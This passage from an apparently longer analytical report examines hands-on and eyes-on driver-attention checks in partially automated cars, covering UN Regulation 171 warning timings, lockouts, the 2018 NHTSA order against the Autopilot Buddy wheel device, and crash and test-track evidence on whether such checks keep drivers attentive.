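Mueller and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the timing of prompts should depend on the driver's record. The car could prompt earlier and escalate faster if a driver had already triggered several alerts on the trip, let them run on, or gone straight back to a phone afterwards. This would shorten the wait before a prompt, which practised drivers rely on, while sparing people who seldom need a reminder. One likely drawback is confusion, since a driver who gets a chime after 15 seconds one day and three seconds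 the next may conclude that the system is faulty.

### Why the car cannot simply switch off

A system fails closed if it stops or withholds an action when the expected human signal does not arrive. This is the obvious response to silence for many machines, such as an electronic door lock that stays locked if nobody enters a code.

Steering assistance on a highway can't safely switch off as soon as a driver fails to respond. At 70 mph with nobody holding the wheel, a car pointing just one degree away from the direction of its lane moves sideways by about half a metre every second. An ordinary car in a standard American highway lane has a little under a metre to spare on each side, so it would be crossing the line within two seconds. A driver who has just ignored half a minute of alarms is very unlikely to correct the steering in that time.

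Under the older European rules, the system nevertheless switched itself off in the end. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) sets out the sequence under UN Regulation 79, which governs steering equipment. The car had to show a warning after at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and add a sound after at most 30. The system deactivated itself after another 30 seconds, by which time a car at 120 km/h would have gone two kilometres.

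The better response is to slow the car while continuing to steer. Mueller and colleagues report that most cars with an emergency slowdown keep lane centring on during it. Slowing makes any collision less severe, since halving the speed removes three-quarters of the car's kinetic energy. It is also hard to ignore, and may regain the attention of a driver who has been dismissing the messages. Some cars also call for help in case the driver is ill.

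Stopping has dangers too, because a stationary car obstructs a live traffic lane and the drivers behind it may be relying on partial automation themselves. Braking hard gives them less time to react, but braking gently leaves the car moving for longer with nobody in charge. At a mild two metres per second squared, a car needs about 16 seconds and 245 metres to stop from 70 mph. The European car-safety rating programme, Euro NCAP (2023), defines the emergency manoeuvre as coming to a controlled stop, or slowing to below 10 km/h, without driver input.

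### The seconds in UN Regulation 171

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) replaced the system switch-off with a vehicle stop. It applies to Level 2 systems in countries that have adopted it, including those in the European Union but not the United States. It requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes, with a separate series of warnings for each. The times below are the latest allowed at speeds above 10 km/h, counted from when the driver lets go or looks away.

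| Latest time | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Visual request to hold the wheel | Request to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration |
| 8 seconds | | Stronger request, always with a sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | | Alert telling the driver to take control immediately |
| 15 seconds | Stronger request, with a sound or vibration | |
| 18 seconds | | Car begins its stopping response |
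| 25 seconds | Car begins its stopping response | |

If the camera shows that the driver is still watching the road, the system can delay the first hands-on request, and the rest of that series, by another five seconds. Manufacturers can also skip stages or start with a stronger one. At 70 mph, a driver who looked away and never responded would travel about 560 metres before the car began its response.

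Drivers must do more to end the later warnings than the earlier ones. A hands-on request requires only a hand on the wheel, which a person can manage half asleep. An eyes-on request ends when the driver looks back at the road or another relevant area, excluding the dashboard, for long enough, and for at least 200 milliseconds. The final alert ends only when the driver has taken over the steering without assistance.

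If the driver still does not respond, paragraph 5.3.7.3 requires the car to activate a risk mitigation function and "come to a safe stop". On a highway, cars that can propose or start their own lane changes must also be able to change lanes during this stop, moving to a slower or emergency lane when there is room to do so safely. This partly addresses the problem of stopping in traffic.

For lane changes, the regulation does use the simple kind of failing closed. If the car proposes a lane change and the driver does not confirm it, the car must not begin the manoeuvre. It also must not begin one while an inattention warning is active. Silence can count as a refusal here because staying in the lane is safe by default. The car cannot withhold its lane-keeping steering in the same way.

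Mütze, who works for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, welcomed the shorter times but objected to letting drivers look away for five seconds. He pointed to a 2006 study in which looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The European Union's separate rules on distraction warnings already used 3.5 seconds at higher speeds, and he asked for that limit or, preferably, two seconds.

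Mütze argues convincingly that longer glances away from the road are riskier, but his case for a limit of exactly two seconds is weaker. The 2006 study predates cars that hold their lane while the driver looks away. Lane-keeping should make a brief glance less dangerous, although drivers who trust the automation may also look away more often. A two-second limit would also interrupt many ordinary glances at a navigation screen. Mütze replies that a display that takes longer than that to read needs redesigning.

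A revision published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) closes some of the gaps that the Autopilot drivers found. Manufacturers must now design their systems to guard against drivers who merely tap the wheel in response to a hands-on request. A driver who looks back at the road and then away again for at least one of the next two seconds gets a new request immediately. The car must also treat repeated first prompts as a sign of inattention, and the manufacturer sets how many prompts count and over what period. Under this rule, a driver who answered every prompt in time could still be penalized.

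The same revision lets manufacturers suspend the hands-on requests on motorways, at up to 130 km/h. When they do, the limit for looking away shortens with speed, from five seconds at 60 km/h to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. The revision therefore adopts Mütze's preferred compromise only for the fastest hands-off driving. The car must also issue a request if the driver's gaze has not moved for a significant time, since a fixed stare may mean that the driver is thinking about something else.

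Governments adopted another revision in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) objects that the new rules let a car on a motorway start manoeuvres such as overtaking on its own while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Its main complaint is that a driver who is looking ahead may not be ready to act.

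GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that in January 2026 China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before amending them, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group answered that each revision added new uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies. The chair of the parent committee said the committee would welcome safety data from all delegations. The exchange suggests that the regulation's limits still rest largely on expert judgement, and that nobody has yet shown how many crashes a five-second limit prevents compared with a limit of three or eight seconds.

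### Lockout and suspension

A slowdown deals with the immediate emergency, while a lockout is meant to affect what the driver does next time. A lockout also prevents the driver from repeating the behaviour on the same trip. According to survey research that Mueller and colleagues cite, regular users of partial automation find attention reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts much more unpleasant, which gives them a reason to respond to reminders early.

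The number of lockouts in the Autopilot study fell from nine in the first week to four, two and then one in the following weeks. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the slowdown and lockout are effective deterrents, especially for people prone to long lapses. The trend fits that conclusion, but the evidence is limited because only four drivers were ever locked out. One of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the penalty did not quickly change that driver's behavior. Escalations that stopped short of a lockout also became rarer over the month, so ordinary practice with the prompts could explain much of the decline.

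Three of the four locked-out drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds. They may not have seen or understood the message, and a lockout will not deter drivers much if they mistake it for a glitch. The slowdown also needs to be followed by a lockout, because without one these drivers could have gone straight back to using the system.

A lockout affects a driver less the later it comes in a drive, because it ends when the drive does. Losing Autosteer ten minutes from home matters far less than losing it ten minutes into a four-hour journey. UN Regulation 171 originally required a lockout only after the car had begun more than one stopping response, and required it to last only until the driver next started the car.

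The 2025 revision is stricter. The system must stay off for at least 30 minutes after three escalated requests within half an hour, two take-control alerts caused by prolonged inattention, or one stopping response. Only time with the car's powertrain active counts, so it seems a driver cannot wait out the penalty with the car switched off. By the end of the drive, the car must also ask the driver to read the information on how to use the system, which might help drivers who do not understand what they did wrong.

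A suspension lasts for days, across trips, so it is about equally severe whenever the last offence occurs. It is aimed at the sort of driver who had 12 lockouts in a month and kept going. It also rests on better evidence than a single lockout, which may occur because a sensor failed to detect a resting hand. Several lockouts in a short period are harder to explain that way. However, the penalty follows a series of events that the driver may not connect. If it applies to the car and not the person, it also punishes everyone else who drives that car.

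Mueller and colleagues could not compare lockouts with suspensions, because their cars' software predated the suspension Tesla added in 2023. In principle, a system has reason to use both, since a lockout suits an isolated lapse and a suspension suits repeated lapses.

Either penalty sends the driver back to manual control. This is probably an improvement for someone who was texting, since the Volvo drivers did such things less often when they drove without assistance. For someone who was falling asleep, it removes lane centring just when it might be most useful, and the right advice is to stop and rest. Harsher penalties also give drivers more reason to prevent the warnings, which they can do either by paying attention or by faking the input the sensor measures.

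## Wheel weights and the 2018 order against their sale

In 2018 a California company was selling a device that supplied this fake input. The $199 Autopilot Buddy imitated the force of a hand on the steering wheel, and the company advertised it as a "Tesla autopilot nag reduction device". According to NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018), published on 19 June, the agency had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. The company had until 29 June to reply and certify that it had ended all marketing, sales and distribution of the device in the United States.

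NHTSA justified the order by saying that the hands-off warning was a safety feature and that the accessory's primary function was to disable it. Deputy administrator Heidi King said this removed "an important safeguard" and could put customers and other road users at risk. The agency cited no crash involving the device and did not argue that the prompt measured attention well, a claim the NTSB had disputed the year before. Even a poor check has some value, though, because a Tesla whose driver has fallen asleep will eventually slow down and stop if it detects no hand, and a device that imitates the hand removes that protection.

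Claims Journal's *Tesla Autopilot ‘Nag Reduction Device’ Targeted by U.S. Agency* quotes a disclaimer on the seller's website that told buyers "your hands must remain on the wheel". A driver who followed that instruction might still reasonably want the device, because torque sensing often misses a hand that is on the wheel and prompts the driver by mistake. Another disclaimer said the device was only for use on a track, although few people need lane centring there. Mays (2018), in *Feds No Friend of Tesla-Tampering 'Autopilot Buddy' Device*, noted that some users appeared to ignore the track-only disclaimer.

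Tesla supported NHTSA's action. Fleishman (2018) reported in *Device That Fools Tesla’s Autopilot Is in Government’s Crosshairs* that by the afternoon of the announcement the website was not accepting American orders and displayed a message expressing hope for a quick resolution. Some American orders may still have been possible, since Mays reached a payment page that accepted a delivery address near Chicago, but Mays did not place an order to test whether it would go through.

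### Whom the law reaches

NHTSA based its authority on the rule that aftermarket devices are motor vehicle equipment. Federal vehicle-safety law covers parts and accessories as well as cars, so the agency can act against a company that doesn't make cars.

Another federal provision, though seemingly more relevant, probably did not protect Autopilot's hands-on prompt. The U.S. Code's *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (2023) forbids manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling certain safety equipment. It covers only equipment installed to comply with a federal safety standard, and no standard required a hands-on prompt. NHTSA did not mention the provision in the advisory. Until 2012 the provision also exempted seat-belt buzzers, an earlier kind of warning that many drivers disliked.

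The ban does not name owners, and NHTSA addressed its letter to a seller, so neither stopped owners from using devices they already had. However, a driver who stops supervising the car may still be breaking state traffic laws.

The letter did not end the trade either. Evans (2023), in *Amazon Pulls Steering Wheel Weights Used to Trick Teslas*, reported that Amazon and Alibaba took down several similar products five years later. Sellers had often advertised these for unrelated purposes, which makes enforcement harder than it was for the Autopilot Buddy, whose slogan made its purpose clear. Electrek's *Tesla’s self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads* (2026) also reports that imitations stayed on the market after the order.

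Part of the difficulty is that NHTSA has little power over the places where people buy such devices. The National Consumers League's *Closing the Pipeline of Dangerous Equipment* (2025), a fact sheet about car equipment in general, explains that the agency can make equipment manufacturers recall a product but cannot make an online marketplace remove a listing. NHTSA has also struggled to locate many foreign sellers. The League wants Congress to let the agency order marketplaces to remove dangerous equipment and either refund buyers or replace what they bought.

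The 2018 order targeted sales, but a Chinese court has punished a driver. Black Belt News Network reports that a man surnamed Wang used a device that imitated a hand's grip on the wheel, set his car to drive while he was drunk, and fell asleep in the passenger seat. Police found him after the car stopped in the middle of a road. A court in Zhejiang province jailed and fined him in September 2025.

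In February 2026 China's Supreme People's Court made this a guiding case, which Caixin Global's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) describes as a way to set one legal standard for courts nationwide. Drivers remain liable even if they leave the driver's seat. According to China Daily (2026), the court also warned that drivers were tampering with safety mechanisms to keep their hands off the wheel for longer. But Wang was both drunk and away from the wheel, so the case does not show how severely a court would treat a sober driver who used a device and stayed in the seat.

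### Why owners wanted one

Many owners had got used to driving with their hands off the wheel. Early versions of Autopilot allowed plenty of this, Mays recalled, although Tesla had always told drivers to hold the wheel. Later software updates stepped up the alerts. After an update in September 2016, Autopilot disengaged if the driver ignored three warnings. The Autopilot Buddy's website promised to restore Autosteer to the way it worked in an earlier version of the software. Electrek reported in 2018 that the device had become somewhat popular after Tesla YouTubers and bloggers promoted it.

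Owners had a better argument when they pointed to false alarms. One user quoted on the seller's website said that Autopilot went through its warnings and switched off even when he had his hands on the wheel as required. The IIHS–MIT study later made such complaints credible.

Trust in the system probably mattered too. After thousands of uneventful miles, a driver may see the prompt as a formality left over from a less capable system. Many Autopilot users in the IIHS survey were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, and drivers who feel that way have little reason to put up with reminders to supervise.

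The owners' argument is strongest for a driver who is holding the wheel and watching the road, because the prompt only draws their eyes away from it. If that driver would watch just as carefully without prompts, removing them might make the drive slightly safer.

But a defeat device also removes the useful prompts. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 checks, it would silence the 60 correct prompts along with the 90 false alarms. It would also keep silencing prompts if a normally careful driver fell ill or dozed off. People who have stopped watching the road are poor judges of whether they still need reminding.

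### Three ways a check stops working

A hands-on prompt can fail because an object supplies the signal, a person responds without watching the road, or the carmaker weakens the check.

| What goes wrong | What the software receives | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| **Substitute signal:** a device imitates a hand | The expected force, though nobody need be supplying it | The carmaker, by making the signal harder to imitate; regulators, by acting against sellers |
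| **Empty response:** a driver tugs the wheel while reading a phone | A genuine response from an inattentive person | The carmaker, by checking where the driver is looking |
| **Relaxed check:** a software change removes prompts | Fewer responses, because the car asks for fewer | The carmaker, by reversing the change; regulators, by requiring it to |

Fixing one of these failures may not fix the others. Software that recognized every defeat device would still accept a tug from a driver who had learned the timing of the prompts and never looked up. Banning the devices would not stop a carmaker from releasing an update that made them unnecessary.

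The number of serious warnings may fall even when drivers pay no more attention than before. A defeat device prevents prompts from appearing, drivers who respond without paying attention keep prompts from escalating, and a less strict check produces fewer prompts. A carmaker therefore cannot treat a fall in serious warnings as evidence of better supervision.

### When the carmaker removes the prompt

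In December 2022 Elon Musk promised to remove the hands-on prompt for users who had driven more than 10,000 miles in FSD Beta, the pre-release version of FSD (Supervised). Electrek reported that Musk expected the change within weeks but did not explain how it would work. It also reported that NHTSA confirmed it had contacted Tesla.

There was a reasonable argument for the change. FSD Beta also monitored drivers with a camera, and the wheel prompt often bothered people who were already holding the wheel. Experienced users might also know better where the system was likely to fail.

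The mileage threshold is harder to defend, because it measures how much someone has used the system, not how well they supervise it. Experience can make supervision worse, as Bainbridge warned. A driver could also have reached 10,000 miles using a defeat device. A record of attentive driving would have been a better qualification, although Tesla would have needed a reliable way to measure it.

Donaldson (2023), NHTSA's acting chief counsel, wrote to Tesla on 26 July about a setting that let people use Autopilot for extended periods without a prompt to apply force to the wheel. NHTSA worried that the setting had reached consumers' cars and that more drivers would try to activate it now that the public knew it existed, which could lead to "greater driver inattention and failure of the driver to properly supervise ...". The letter does not mention Musk's promise, so this may not be the option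 he had in mind.

With the letter came a special order, a legally binding demand for information, which NHTSA issued as part of a defect investigation into Autopilot that it had opened in August 2021. Tesla had to answer ten requests by 25 August. Among other things, NHTSA wanted to know:

- when Tesla had introduced the setting, and how many engineering and consumer vehicles had it installed or switched on;
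- how someone could activate or reverse it, and how it changed the timing of prompts and the warnings that drivers received;
- why Tesla had put it in consumers' cars, which owners were eligible, and what it planned for the next year;
- what Tesla had learned from driving with it, including any reports of crashes or near misses.

These questions distinguish testing by a company's own engineers from a change to what ordinary drivers experience. An engineer may have a good reason to drive without prompts, and perhaps a test plan and special training. A customer who finds the same setting has only the ordinary instructions to pay attention. NHTSA also asked for the engineers' test plans.

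A responsible Tesla officer had to sign the answers under oath. Failing to answer fully carried a penalty of up to $26,315 a day, capped at about $131.6 million, which would take nearly 14 years to reach at the maximum rate. Falsifying or withholding information could bring up to 15 years in prison, which was probably a stronger incentive for the officer than the fines.

NHTSA told the accessory company to stop selling its device but asked the carmaker to explain itself. The different treatment is defensible because the Autopilot Buddy had little purpose beyond silencing the warning, while a carmaker might remove one kind of prompt because it had a better check to replace it. But a driver who has stopped watching the road is in the same danger whether a device or a software setting silenced the prompt.

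### Making a false signal harder to use

One countermeasure is for software to check over time whether the force on the wheel is too steady to come from a person. The force from a hand tends to vary as the driver moves and the car follows the road, whereas the force from an inert object is more predictable. But an attentive driver's resting hand can also be very still, so a strict test would bring back many of the false alarms that made owners want a device.

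The car could instead require a new action after each prompt and ignore any force already on the wheel. An object that applies a constant force would then fail to satisfy the prompt. But drivers who were correctly holding the wheel would have to respond to every prompt, and an inattentive driver could still respond without looking up.

Railways have had a similar problem with the dead-man's pedal, which stops a train if the driver's foot comes off it. The *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision* (Foisy, 1986) examined a collision in Alberta that year that killed 23 people. It found that crews routinely disabled these pedals and that a newer reset control was harder to tamper with.

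If a system adds a second signal, a driver has to imitate both. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* describes using torque and camera monitoring together, and improving them, to reduce misuse. How much this helps depends on how the software combines the two signals. The table below reuses the invented example of 900 attentive and 100 inattentive cases, and adds a device that always supplies the wheel signal but does not affect the camera.

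| When the car prompts | Misses without device | Misses with device | False alarms without device | False alarms with device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel signal missing | 40 | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Camera signal missing | 20 | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Either signal missing | 8 | 20 | 171 | 90 |
| Both signals missing | 52 | 100 | 9 | 0 |

If a car prompts the driver only when both the wheel sensor's signal and the camera's are missing, a device that fools the wheel sensor disables the whole check, however good the camera is. The same weakness affects a car that falls back on the wheel sensor whenever its camera cannot see the driver. Prompting when either signal is missing keeps the camera's protection, although some drivers have used objects to fool cameras too.

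Penalties have limited effect against substitute signals. Lockouts and suspensions follow unanswered prompts, and a working device prevents those. To penalize a driver who uses one, the car would need other evidence of tampering, such as a wheel signal that continued after the driver had left the seat. That evidence would have to be fairly strong, because a mistaken suspension would punish a driver for holding the wheel too still. Criminal penalties also depend on detection, and police found Wang only after his car had stopped in the road.

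Paragraph 5.1.3 of UN Regulation 171 requires carmakers to take "effective measures to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver" and against unauthorized modification of the system's hardware or software. They must demonstrate this to the approval authority through an audit of their safety approach and the relevant tests. After the 2018 order, no carmaker could plausibly claim that the use of wheel weights was unforeseeable.

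The paragraph does not define "effective", so its effect depends largely on what the authority demands. A carmaker cannot anticipate every imitation, but the authority can reasonably require it to show that its system resists the kinds already on the market. The wording on modification covers a different kind of tampering, such as using hacked devices to enable FSD in countries that have not approved it. Electrek reports that Tesla cracked down on more than 100,000 cars whose owners had done this.

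The regulation also makes it harder for a carmaker to relax the check without official approval. It requires an identifier for the software relevant to a car's approval and sets out how to extend that approval when the vehicle type changes. A manufacturer would presumably have to satisfy the authority before sending drivers an update that dropped the required hands-on requests. In the United States, some customers' cars already had Tesla's setting when NHTSA was asking the company about it.

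## Judging the check by crashes and experiments

NHTSA asked about the hidden setting as part of a larger investigation, by then almost two years old, into whether Autopilot kept drivers attentive. A carmaker's prompt records can't answer that question, because they show only whether drivers complied with the prompts. Judging attentiveness requires evidence of what drivers did when a hazard appeared and the car failed to react. NHTSA looked for that evidence in crash records, while researchers in Sweden staged the hazard on a test track.

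### NHTSA's 956 crashes

The investigation began in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier crashes. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA22-002) in June 2022 and closed it in April 2024. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

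Investigators worked from onboard video, event data recorders and vehicle logs for 446 of these crashes, which happened between early 2018 and August 2022. The other 510 happened over the following year, and for those they relied mostly on Tesla's written accounts because they had video and logs for only some.

| How NHTSA sorted the crashes | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
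| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver seems to have switched off Autosteer by accident, leaving cruise control on | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| There was too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully engaged, or the crash was unrelated to it | 81 | 7 |
| The car was using FSD Beta | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| **Total** | **956** | **29** |

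NHTSA set aside the last five groups, which totaled 489 crashes, and based its findings on the remaining 467. The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA also reports that they injured 49, but in its own table it lists all 49 injuries under the 143 frontal crashes in the earlier batch, so the true total is probably higher.

To judge whether drivers had been watching, investigators estimated how long each hazard would have been visible to an attentive person. They had enough data to do this for 109 of those 143 crashes. In 59 of the 109, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel more than 150 metres. In 19 of the 59, it was visible for at least ten seconds. Another 42 hazards were visible for two to five seconds, and eight for less than two.

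Investigators could also reconstruct the driver's response in 135 crashes. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82 percent of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78 percent. In one of NHTSA's examples, a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

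The braking and steering figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a driver who brakes early usually doesn't crash and so isn't in the file. Late braking would therefore be common in any collection of frontal crashes, including those without driver assistance. NHTSA gives no comparison with unassisted driving. The visibility estimates are stronger evidence, because a driver who does nothing about an obstacle in plain view for ten seconds has either not seen it or not understood it.

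Even so, NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), goes beyond the measurements. It describes all 211 frontal crashes as leaving an attentive driver adequate time to "avoid or mitigate" the collision, but investigators had reported timings for only 109, and in eight of those the driver had less than two seconds. NHTSA reasons that even a late response can make a crash less severe, which is true but does little to show whether the driver had been watching.

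The 111 accidental switch-offs raise a different problem with torque sensing. Turning the wheel too hard cancels Autosteer while the car keeps its speed, and a driver who hasn't noticed may let it drift out of the lane. Investigators examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 the car crashed within five seconds of losing steering assistance. A driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said it can be hard to show the car a hand on the wheel without switching Autopilot off. Hands-on prompts may therefore have led to some of these crashes, though NHTSA does not report how many followed a prompt.

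### Passing the check on the way to a crash

NHTSA's most important finding for designers of attention checks is that drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". The 2024 documents do not include the number of such drivers, but an earlier NHTSA document has figures for some of the crashes it investigated.

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, all on controlled-access highways. In the crashes with video, the scene ahead was visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In all 11 crashes for which detailed data survived, the car had registered hands on the wheel in the lead-up to impact, but no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before it.

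Few of them had received a recent prompt, though the document gives two accounts that do not quite match. In one, nine of the 11 cars had shown no alert until the last minute before the collision, and four of those had shown none at all since the driver last engaged Autopilot. In the other, only two drivers received an alert in the final five minutes. By either account, most of these drivers were satisfying the check as they approached a parked fire engine or police car at highway speed.

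NHTSA also had detailed logs for 43 crashes of all kinds, and in 37 of them the car registered hands on the wheel in the last second before the crash. That figure is less informative because it includes any driver who looked up and grabbed the wheel just before impact. Both figures show that the car was detecting the signal it checks for, but neither proves that the drivers' hands were on the wheel.

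The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes in which the drivers had used the wheel very differently, but neither responded to the hazard ahead. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Model S drove under a semitrailer crossing the highway. The NTSB found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. During those 37 minutes, the car detected force on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of the time. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and sounded a first chime on six of them, but the driver always responded well enough to satisfy the system before the second chime.

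The software made this easy because, above 45 mph, it waited one to five minutes before the first prompt and let the driver restart the sequence as often as he liked. His last action, nearly two minutes before the crash, was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph. The car never detected the truck, so it gave no collision warning and did not brake. The NTSB blamed both the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention.

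The driver who died in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 had touched the wheel far more. Gardner Web's *Tesla Driver in Autopilot Fatality Reported Problems* reports that Autopilot was on for the last 18 minutes and 55 seconds before the crash, and that the Model X detected force on the wheel for about two-thirds of that time. ISHN's *Driver mystery behind Tesla crash* reports that the car detected his hands for 34 of the last 60 seconds, and that the car's three alerts all came more than 15 minutes before the crash.

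Then Autosteer steered the car left, out of the lane and towards the end of a concrete barrier. CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today's ADAS Systems* (2020) reports that this began about 5.9 seconds and 560 feet before impact. From then on, the car detected no force on the wheel, and the driver did not brake.

A stricter hands-on rule would have caught the Williston driver early in his trip. It would have helped very little at Mountain View, where even a prompt after five seconds, the current UN limit, would have left the driver about one second to act. Checking where he was looking might have worked better, since the NTSB partly blamed smartphone use. Torque sensing also misses resting hands, so both men may have held the wheel for longer than the logs show. If so, time with hands on the wheel is an even worse guide to whether a driver will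 respond.

### What a file of crashes leaves out

These cases show that a driver can pass the check without supervising the car, but not that the check was useless. To judge its usefulness, NHTSA would need to know how often cars register hands on the wheel during ordinary driving.

Autopilot registered hands on the wheel in 37 of the 43 crashes, but we can't tell from this whether the signal is useful without knowing how often Autopilot normally registers hands. The investigation's published findings do not give that figure. If it is 86 percent, and we ignore the possibility of last-second grabs, drivers crash at the same rate with the signal as without it. If it is 97 percent, drivers with a hand registered crash only about a fifth as often per hour as the others, and the signal looks quite useful. If it is 50 percent, they crash about six times as often.

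The file also cannot include the crashes that prompts prevented. A driver who hears a chime, looks up from a phone and brakes for a stopped truck leaves no crash for NHTSA to review. The same would be true of a much better check, so counting the remaining crashes cannot show how many the check prevented.

Some companies' crashes are also more likely to be reported than others'. Tesla's cars can report a crash over a mobile connection, whereas most of the rival companies NHTSA questioned mainly wait for customers to file claims. NHTSA's *Summary Report Standing General Order ADAS L2* warns that such differences may affect which crashes companies report. The NTSB found that Ford had no way of learning about two reportable crashes involving its cars. Tesla therefore has a large share of reported crashes partly because it learns about more of them. NHTSA accepted this, and said it had relied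 on the circumstances of the crashes rather than simply comparing counts.

Tesla agreed to a recall in December 2023 without accepting NHTSA's analysis. It usually defends Autopilot with statistics. After an NTSB report on a Model S that had hit a stopped fire truck, the company told Consumer Reports that owners had driven billions of miles on Autopilot and that its data indicated they were safer than people driving without assistance.

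NHTSA answered arguments of this kind in 2024 by pointing to gaps in Tesla's crash data. Tesla may not learn of a crash if the car has no mobile signal or the impact damages the antenna. It mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device, and airbags deployed in only 18 percent of the crashes reported to US police in 2021. NHTSA's own review found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telemetry had missed.

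Those gaps make it misleading to compare Tesla's figures with national totals of police-reported crashes. They matter less when comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot, because minor crashes are missing from both groups. The bigger problem with that comparison is that Tesla intends Autosteer mainly for highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose unassisted drivers crash once every 5 million miles on highways and once every million miles in cities, and drive equal distances on each. Overall, they crash about once every 1.7 million miles. Suppose also that people use Autopilot only on highways and crash once every 4 million miles with it on. The company could truthfully report that drivers go 2.4 times as far between crashes on Autopilot, even though they crash 25 percent more often than unassisted drivers on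 the same roads.

Even a fair comparison of that sort would measure Autopilot as a whole, including its automatic steering and braking. To isolate the effect of the attention check, a carmaker has to vary only the check. Tesla could do this with a software update that gave a random half of its cars a stricter check some months before the rest. If serious crashes on Autopilot occurred once every 5 million miles, each half would need to cover roughly 1.8 billion Autopilot miles for an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction. With two million cars in total, averaging 250 Autopilot miles a month, that would take about seven months. Tesla would also have to compare the two groups' crashes across all driving, in case Autopilot crashes fell only because the stricter check led inattentive drivers to switch Autopilot off.

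### Eyes on the obstacle

Crash investigators usually have to infer where a driver was looking, but researchers filmed it in the Volvo test-track experiments. Pipkorn and colleagues reanalyzed the experiments and showed that requiring hands on the wheel did not make drivers steer earlier around the object in their lane. According to the original report by Victor and colleagues, all the drivers were also subject to a check on their eyes.

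This check was better than any that a carmaker could have sold at the time. A test leader in the back seat watched each driver on video and triggered a message after any long glance away from the road, or several shorter ones. If the driver ignored it, a stronger reminder followed, this time with a sound. Drivers in the hands-on group got a separate reminder after five seconds with their hands off the wheel.

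The reminders improved compliance by keeping drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. But Victor and colleagues report that 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) still crashed while looking at the object. The drivers had been told in their instructions that the car might not handle an object in its lane, and 60 of the 76 had received classroom training. The object had also been briefly visible about 11 seconds ahead, as the car passed over a crest, before the vehicle in front hid it again.

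Of the 46 drivers who met the garbage bag, 13 hit it, and 8 of the 30 who met the balloon car hit that. None of these 21 drivers braked, and about half never began to steer, because most expected the car to act. The similar proportions suggest that the collisions can't be explained by drivers simply not minding running over a bag.

This makes NHTSA's file harder to interpret, because a driver who is reading a phone and a driver who is watching the obstacle and waiting for the car to brake both respond late, and the vehicle logs would look alike. The fire truck crash began much as the track test did, with the vehicle ahead changing lanes. The Tesla then sped up from 21 mph towards its set speed of 80 mph and hit the truck at 31 mph. The driver told the NTSB he didn't see the truck until after the crash, so a camera that checked his gaze might have helped him. It would not have helped the Volvo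 drivers, who were already looking in the right place. Victor and colleagues conclude that a key part of engagement is understanding that one needs to act, and they want designs that leave the driver in no doubt about it.

The drivers' earlier behaviour gave some warning. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), Tivesten, Victor and colleagues reviewed the full half-hour drive for 54 of the participants. Those who later crashed tended to have looked at the road ahead less, stared unusually fixedly at it, or taken a long time to respond to reminders. Low attention to the road was the most common pattern, found in 70 percent of those who crashed. An attention check that records only whether the driver eventually responded leaves out the response time, which may be among the more useful things it could measure. However, the researchers already knew who had crashed when they identified these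 patterns, so the patterns may predict crashes less well in other drivers.

Everyone in the experiment drove with the reminders, so it can't show how many more people would have crashed without them. It also lasted only half an hour on an almost empty track, while owners have months to grow more trusting of the system or, after a few frights, less so.

Unassisted driving is another useful baseline. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people supervising a hands-off system made their first evasive manoeuvre significantly later than people driving manually, with less time left before a collision. Most of the manual drivers acted before the hazard became pressing. A demanding test of an attention check would be whether it gets people supervising the system to act as early as manual drivers do.

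### Autopilot and its rivals

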